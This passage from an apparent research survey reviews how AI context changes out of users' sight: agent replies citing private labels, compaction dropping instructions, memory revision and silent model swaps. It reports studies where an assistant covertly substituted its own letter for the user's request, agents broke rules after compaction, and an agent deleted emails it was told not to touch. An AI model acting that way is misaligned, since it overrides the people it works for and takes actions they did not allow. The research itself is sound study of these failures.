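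It is unclear whether the notices contributed to this. Karny and colleagues did not test them separately from the third group's other features, which were the updating chart, a history of each trait and several visual cues. A notice also appeared after every message, however small the change, so users may have learned to ignore them. The updating chart did not significantly improve participants' estimates of the model's scores at the end of the conversation, which is the closest measure of whether they knew the current context. But participants had not been asked to rate the end specifically, so this is not a fair test of whether they knew.

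Two users of the fixed chart illustrate the possible effects of an outdated statement of context. The chart showed the chatbot as slightly empathetic, but the chatbot became much less empathetic when one user started asking about personal finance. That user noticed that the chart no longer matched the replies and rated the chatbot as unempathetic. The other user relied on the chart and rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, although the chatbot's scores had indicated honesty for most of the conversation. Karny and colleagues picked these users as contrasting cases, so the two cases don't show how common either response is. But they suggest that restating an outdated context could be worse than saying nothing, at least for users who trust the explainer.

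An assistant can also depart from the user's intentions openly or covertly. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested assistants that put their understanding of a user's earlier messages ahead of the current instruction, in an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant substituted its own version of a letter, which asked for a suspension, 75% of people sent it, and 11 of them said they finally wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they wanted. This fits the idea that people miss a change nobody points out. However, the assistants also differed in what they did, and some of the people who sent the suspension letter may have been persuaded by it.

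The evidence for simply telling people about a change is weaker. *What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025) describes a system that began asking users to show their tools to a camera, which confused them. After the developers added an explanation that a new model needed to learn from the images, users reported less confusion. There was no comparison group, and the explanation gave the reason for the change as well as announcing it.

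Tory and Setlur came closer to a controlled comparison in a 2019 study, described in *Conversational AI Threads for Visualizing Multidimensional Datasets* (2023). People asked a chatbot to create charts, and could keep or drop the current context explicitly, with phrases like "start over", or implicitly, with phrases like "add to this". But the user signalled the change, and the system had to follow.

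Displaying the context continuously might make announcements less necessary. Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026), in *Souffleur*, had 48 people plan or reflect on something aloud with a voice assistant. Half had an ordinary transcript on their phones, and the others had a short list of topics showing what they had decided and what was still open. A game interrupted each conversation. The two groups did not differ reliably in how quickly they resumed, how easily they followed the conversation or how much they remembered. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference. Almost everyone resumed on the right topic with either display, which left little room for improvement. The assistant had also paused during the game, so the context did not change while people were away.

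## Agent work, memory and model updates that the user does not see

The voice assistant that Wolter and colleagues tested paused while people played a game, so nothing had changed when they came back. AI agents, however, keep working while the user is away. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and it may make dozens of these calls before it writes to the user again.

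Every step changes the agent's context. Tools return results, and the agent writes notes for later use. When a new session begins, the software may load notes from earlier sessions as memory. If the history outgrows the context window, the software replaces it with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Users see little of this and often read only the final reply.

### A reply that cites "R07"

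*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan et al., 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 5. The user wanted a small language model to answer questions about long documents almost as well as a large one, and asked the agent to survey the area and suggest directions. The agent made 41 tool calls, including five literature searches and 22 simulated studies. It then reported that a search technique called HyDE had helped with scientific documents and hurt with legal ones, "exactly R07's stated failure mode".

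R07 was the literature index's identifier for a paper, and the user had never seen the index. The reply also claimed to refine a result from R09, another paper the user couldn't identify. It added that the software had silently ignored the setting `reader_size: 70B`, which existed only in the agent's work. The setting looks like the size of a large model, so the user would want to know whether the studies had included a model that large.

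Jiang and colleagues divide the agent's context into what the user has seen and what is private to the agent. The user has seen their own messages, the files they provided and the agent's earlier replies. The private context is everything else the agent produced or received. An information gap is an expression in the reply that the user can't interpret because the information they need is in neither the reply nor what they have already seen. A reply fails if it has at least one information gap, is in the wrong language, or doesn't answer the request.

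"R07" is easier to deal with than the loan explainer's "approved", because the user can tell that something is missing and ask about it. But a short description of the paper would have saved them the extra turn.

### A model that reads as the user would

Jiang and colleagues counted failures by using a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a stand-in for the user. They instructed it to act as someone who knows the field and wrote the requests but has not seen the agent's work. The model first lists the questions the user would need answered to understand the reply, tying each to a phrase in the reply. It then looks for answers near that phrase, in the rest of the reply and in what the user has seen, and must quote the passage that answers each question. A question with no such passage counts as an information gap.

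Five researchers also judged 300 replies without seeing the agent's work. The reader model agreed with the majority on 246 of them, or 82%. Chance agreement would have been about 55%, which gives

κ = (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60.

Each researcher's agreement with the majority of the other four ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, so the reader model was about as reliable as one person. It was somewhat harsh, failing 34 of the 109 replies that most researchers passed and passing only 20 of the 191 that most failed.

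The main test used eight models on four projects with scripted requests and produced 480 replies. The reader model marked 54% of them as failures. If it made mistakes at the same rates as on the 300 replies, the true figure would be about 39%. However, in a later check of 83 replies, people marked 52% as failures on average and the reader model marked 51%, so 54% may be about right.

This method probably misses some misunderstandings like the loan applicant's. Suppose an agent writes "the second approach", meaning the second in its own notes, but an earlier reply listed approaches in a different order. The reader model could find a second approach in that list, quote it and pass the reply. Neither the reader model nor a user could tell that the agent meant something else.

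### Which replies failed

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 30%, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest, at 82%. The other six models failed on 48% to 65% of their replies. The table shows what was wrong with the 258 failed replies, some of which had several faults.

| Fault | Share of failed replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to something the user has not seen | 46% | "R03", a paper in the index |
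| Label the agent invented | 42% | "crn_hierbm25_L" |
| Request not answered | 28% | A list of changes without the result |
| Unexplained term from the field | 24% | "CUPED adjustment" |
| Wrong language | 7% | English for a Chinese-speaking user |
| Missing background | 2% | Two scores without the sample size |

About 24% of the invented labels first appeared in files the agent had written, and another 23% in memory loaded from earlier sessions. A label the agent invented on Monday could therefore appear in Wednesday's reply, when the agent no longer had access to the conversation in which it chose the name.

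Replies after three or more rounds of tool calls failed 70% of the time, compared with 40% after one or two rounds and 48% after none. Part of this difference comes from the mix of models in each group, since Claude Opus 5 typically used five rounds before replying and GPT-5.6 Sol used one. But six of the eight models, taken individually, also failed more often after three or more rounds than after none.

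None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed replies contained an invented label. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents can do the work without using such labels in their replies. They are probably right, although GPT-5.6 Sol did less work between replies and so had fewer labels to use.

The agents' general instructions required them to keep notes but gave no information about who would read the replies. Companies may give their products better instructions, so these rates don't necessarily apply to finished assistants.

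### Telling the agent what to write

Jiang and colleagues then had the agents write their replies again at 256 points in these conversations, under different conditions. They also had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite the agents' replies. A separate model checked every reply against the full record of the work and counted errors and omitted results.

| How the reply was written | Failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
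|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
| With a notice about what the user had seen | 50% | 1.34 |
| With requirements for the reply | 43% | 1.07 |
| In a new conversation, from the work record | 47% | 1.37 |
| In a new conversation, from a list of results | 49% | 1.45 |
| In a new conversation, with requirements | 42% | 1.16 |
| Rewritten by DeepSeek V4 Pro, with requirements | 36% | 1.13 |

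The notice told the agent that the user had not seen its tool calls, outputs or notes. The requirements repeated this and instructed the agent to answer the latest message first, then report what it did, the result, the next step and where to check the evidence. They also instructed it to define every name the user had not seen. Failures were 2.7 percentage points lower with the notice, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval −5.2 to 11.2). The requirements reduced failures by 9.8 points (3.0 to 16.8).

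Jiang and colleagues infer that models can write for the user but need to know what this involves. Their test doesn't fully establish that, because they put the notice in the opening instructions but the requirements in a message just before the reply. A reminder just before the reply might have helped even without the requirements. The two intervals also overlap considerably.

The rewriting model had the work record, so it could replace an unfamiliar name with what the name referred to, such as changing "read_file" to "the file-viewing tool". Five people who didn't know which version they were reading marked 52% of the original replies and 32% of the rewrites as failures, which supports the reader model's result. Some of the gain may come from the choice of model, though, because DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on only 34% of its own replies when given the same requirements.

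Another option is to generate several replies and choose a usable one. When given the requirements, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced a usable reply at 52% of points in one attempt, 84% in four and 97% in sixteen. The software would still need a way to recognise the usable reply. If it used the reader model for this, it would select some replies that the reader model had wrongly passed.

### Instructions lost in a summary

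Compaction can cause the opposite problem, in which the user still has context that the agent has lost. An instruction from the start of the conversation may still be on the user's screen but missing from the summary the agent now works from. The user would reasonably believe that the instruction still applies.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break such rules after compaction. In one task, the rule is never to email anyone outside the company. The agent does some unrelated work, the software compacts the history, and the user then asks for an email to an outside lawyer. If *H* is the history, *C*(*H*) its summary, *r* the final request and *v* the probability that model *M* breaks the rule, the effect of compaction is

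Δ = *v*(*M*, [*C*(*H*); *r*]) − *v*(*M*, [*H*; *r*]).

Across nine tasks and seven models, the agents never broke the rule when they had the full history, but they broke it 30% of the time after compaction. The rate after compaction was 59% for two of the models and zero for GLM-5.1. The agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary dropped it and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. These episodes include some in which Chen deliberately tried to get the rule removed. Agents that had never received the rule broke it 47% of the time, so losing the rule often did not lead to a violation.

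In another test, with GLM-5.1, the agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the rule was put back. The agent also obeyed the rule in a long conversation without compaction, which suggests that the violations came from deleting the rule, not from the conversation's length. But that conversation had only 5,900 tokens (words or fragments of words), and current agents handle hundreds of thousands.

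Compaction increased violations most for an organisation's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often follow the second kind of rule without being told to, so testing only for obvious dangers would miss most of the problem.

Chen also used very short summaries. As the limit increased from 15 to 300 words, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. The 30% figure therefore applies to compaction into very short summaries. Copying the rule word for word into the context after each compaction took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations in ordinary use. This works only if the software can identify and quote the rule.

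### Why losses differ between tests

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on a report that an AI agent had deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the conversation was compacted into a summary. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

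When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number fell to 13. Users could therefore prevent many of these mistakes by repeating the instruction, if they knew that compaction had just happened. Some would remain, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction that is in its context.

In larger tests, Wang and colleagues' compaction methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that 81% survived the next compaction in 44 real coding sessions. Several differences could explain the gap, including that Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and often joined many separate conversations on similar topics into one, with the instruction at the start of the first. A summariser might well treat such an instruction as part of a finished conversation, even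 when it included the words "for the rest of this session".

The 81% average also hides differences between kinds of instruction. Summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that agents can recover instructions about what to build by rereading their own files. For example, a half-finished program shows what the user wanted built, but not which folder to leave untouched.

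The losses also grew with repeated compaction. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, summaries omitted an average of 0.9 rules after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Task scores barely changed for the models with the largest context windows, so a user who judged the agent by its finished work might not notice the missing rules.

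Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, and add the list to the context after compaction. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. Software could also show users this list so they can correct it.

Using another model to catch altered instructions may be less effective. Bensen showed models from ten families the exchange in which a promise to later unify some code had apparently become a ban on unifying it, and none identified the reversal without help. But Bensen's reading of the exchange is debatable, so the models may not all have been wrong.

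An agent can't tell the user that it has lost an instruction if it has no record of that instruction. The surrounding software is better able to do this, because it starts the compaction and has both the old history and the new summary. It could compare the two before discarding anything and tell the user which instructions the summary omits.

### Answers that change as the agent reads

Context can also shift without anything being deleted. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after the models debated another model or read long texts. By "beliefs" they mean the positions that models state or act on. GPT-5 changed its position on 54.7% of moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate about them. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading books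 and other texts by political and historical figures.

There were only two possible positions, so a model that chose at random the second time would change half its answers. GPT-5's first answer was therefore almost no guide to its answer after the debate. Changing position can be right, since a model should respond to good arguments and new facts. But users may not have seen those arguments, and would expect the answer they got last time.

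The shifts were smaller when models did their own research, which is closer to what agents do. Between 2% and 11% of stated positions changed, depending on the model. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices. So asking an agent whether its view has changed may not reveal how it will act. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

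This kind of shift would be hard for an explainer to announce. It could report that it had read a certain book, but its record has no entry showing that it now leans towards gun control. The software could ask the model the same few questions before and after a long task, and tell the user if the answers differed.

### What current assistants announce

Companies handle compaction differently. The Claude app summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears its context limit. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, users may occasionally notice Claude "organizing its thoughts" while this happens. That phrase hardly makes it clear that the model will now work from a summary. The app keeps the full chat history for Claude to consult, which helps if Claude has a reason to look for what the summary left out.

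AWS's *Chat history compaction in Amazon Q Developer* describes how Amazon's coding assistant displays a notification suggesting compaction when the context window is about 80% full. If the user starts the compaction, the assistant displays the resulting summary, so the user can check it for missing instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, compacts "silently" by default, according to a copy of its documentation, but users can turn on a brief notice.

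Some software has no standard way to pass on such a notice. The Agent Client Protocol connects agents to the programs people use them in, such as code editors. According to a proposal to extend it, the protocol can report how full the context window is, but not that the agent is compacting its context.

Claude Code, a coding agent, gives users more ways to inspect its context. According to Anthropic's documentation, the context includes instructions and memory loaded before the user types anything, as well as content that never appears on the screen. The command `/context` shows what is taking up space and which memory files the agent has loaded. After compaction, the software rereads up to five recently changed files, but rules that apply only to particular files drop out of the context until the agent opens one of those files again. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must persist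 into the project's main instruction file.

These commands help only users who know when to check, which was also the pilots' difficulty with mode labels.

Memory in ChatGPT has become harder to follow as it has become more capable. The original 2024 version saved items only during a conversation, often because the user had asked it to. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now builds memory from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This prevents errors such as recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has gone home, but it also means the record can change between conversations without any action by the user.

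Users can read and correct a summary of these memories. A list of sources may also appear below a reply that drew on personal information. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply, and that the summary may leave out details. A user can therefore use the list to confirm that ChatGPT used a particular memory, but not to rule out others. The reply could also restate the memory it relies on, as in "Since you're back in California, ..."

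### When the model itself changes

Even if the conversation and memory stay the same, a new model may interpret them differently. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people had learned when to trust a model's advice. They found that an update that made the model more accurate could still make the person and model perform worse together, because the new model made mistakes where the old one had been reliable.

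They measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications and the new one on 85. If the new model is right on all of the original 80, compatibility is 100%. But it could be right on as few as 65 of them and on all 20 that the old model got wrong, which makes compatibility 81%. Someone who had learned exactly when to trust the old model would then accept 15 wrong answers from the new one.

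Bansal and colleagues proposed training the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old one got right. This makes the update easier for existing users but may reduce accuracy somewhat. Telling users where the model had changed would avoid that loss, though they would have to learn the new pattern of errors.

A model update can also change the model's explanations. In *Watch Out for Updates* (2023), Wang and Yin varied how similar a model's explanations were before and after an update. This didn't affect how often people followed the model's advice, but it could affect how much they said they trusted the model and how satisfied they were. Reported trust is therefore a poor guide to whether people have adjusted their behaviour after an update.

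Chatbot companies have since replaced models in the middle of conversations. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it retired GPT-4o and several other models. According to release notes quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), ChatGPT would automatically switch old conversations to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Many users on a ChatGPT forum complained about losing GPT-4o. In March 2026, OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 and moved its conversations to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI listed both changes in release notes, which many users never read.

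Some switches last for only one message. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could pass sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users received no notification. Users would therefore have a reason to ask only if they noticed a change, such as a sudden shift in tone.

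Compatibility is harder to measure for chatbots than for loan models, because most replies are not simply right or wrong. Switching models could matter after compaction, when the new model has to work from the old one's summary. In Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 broke the organisation's rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summary and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. The new model may be able to follow the user's instructions, but it doesn't receive any that the summary left out.
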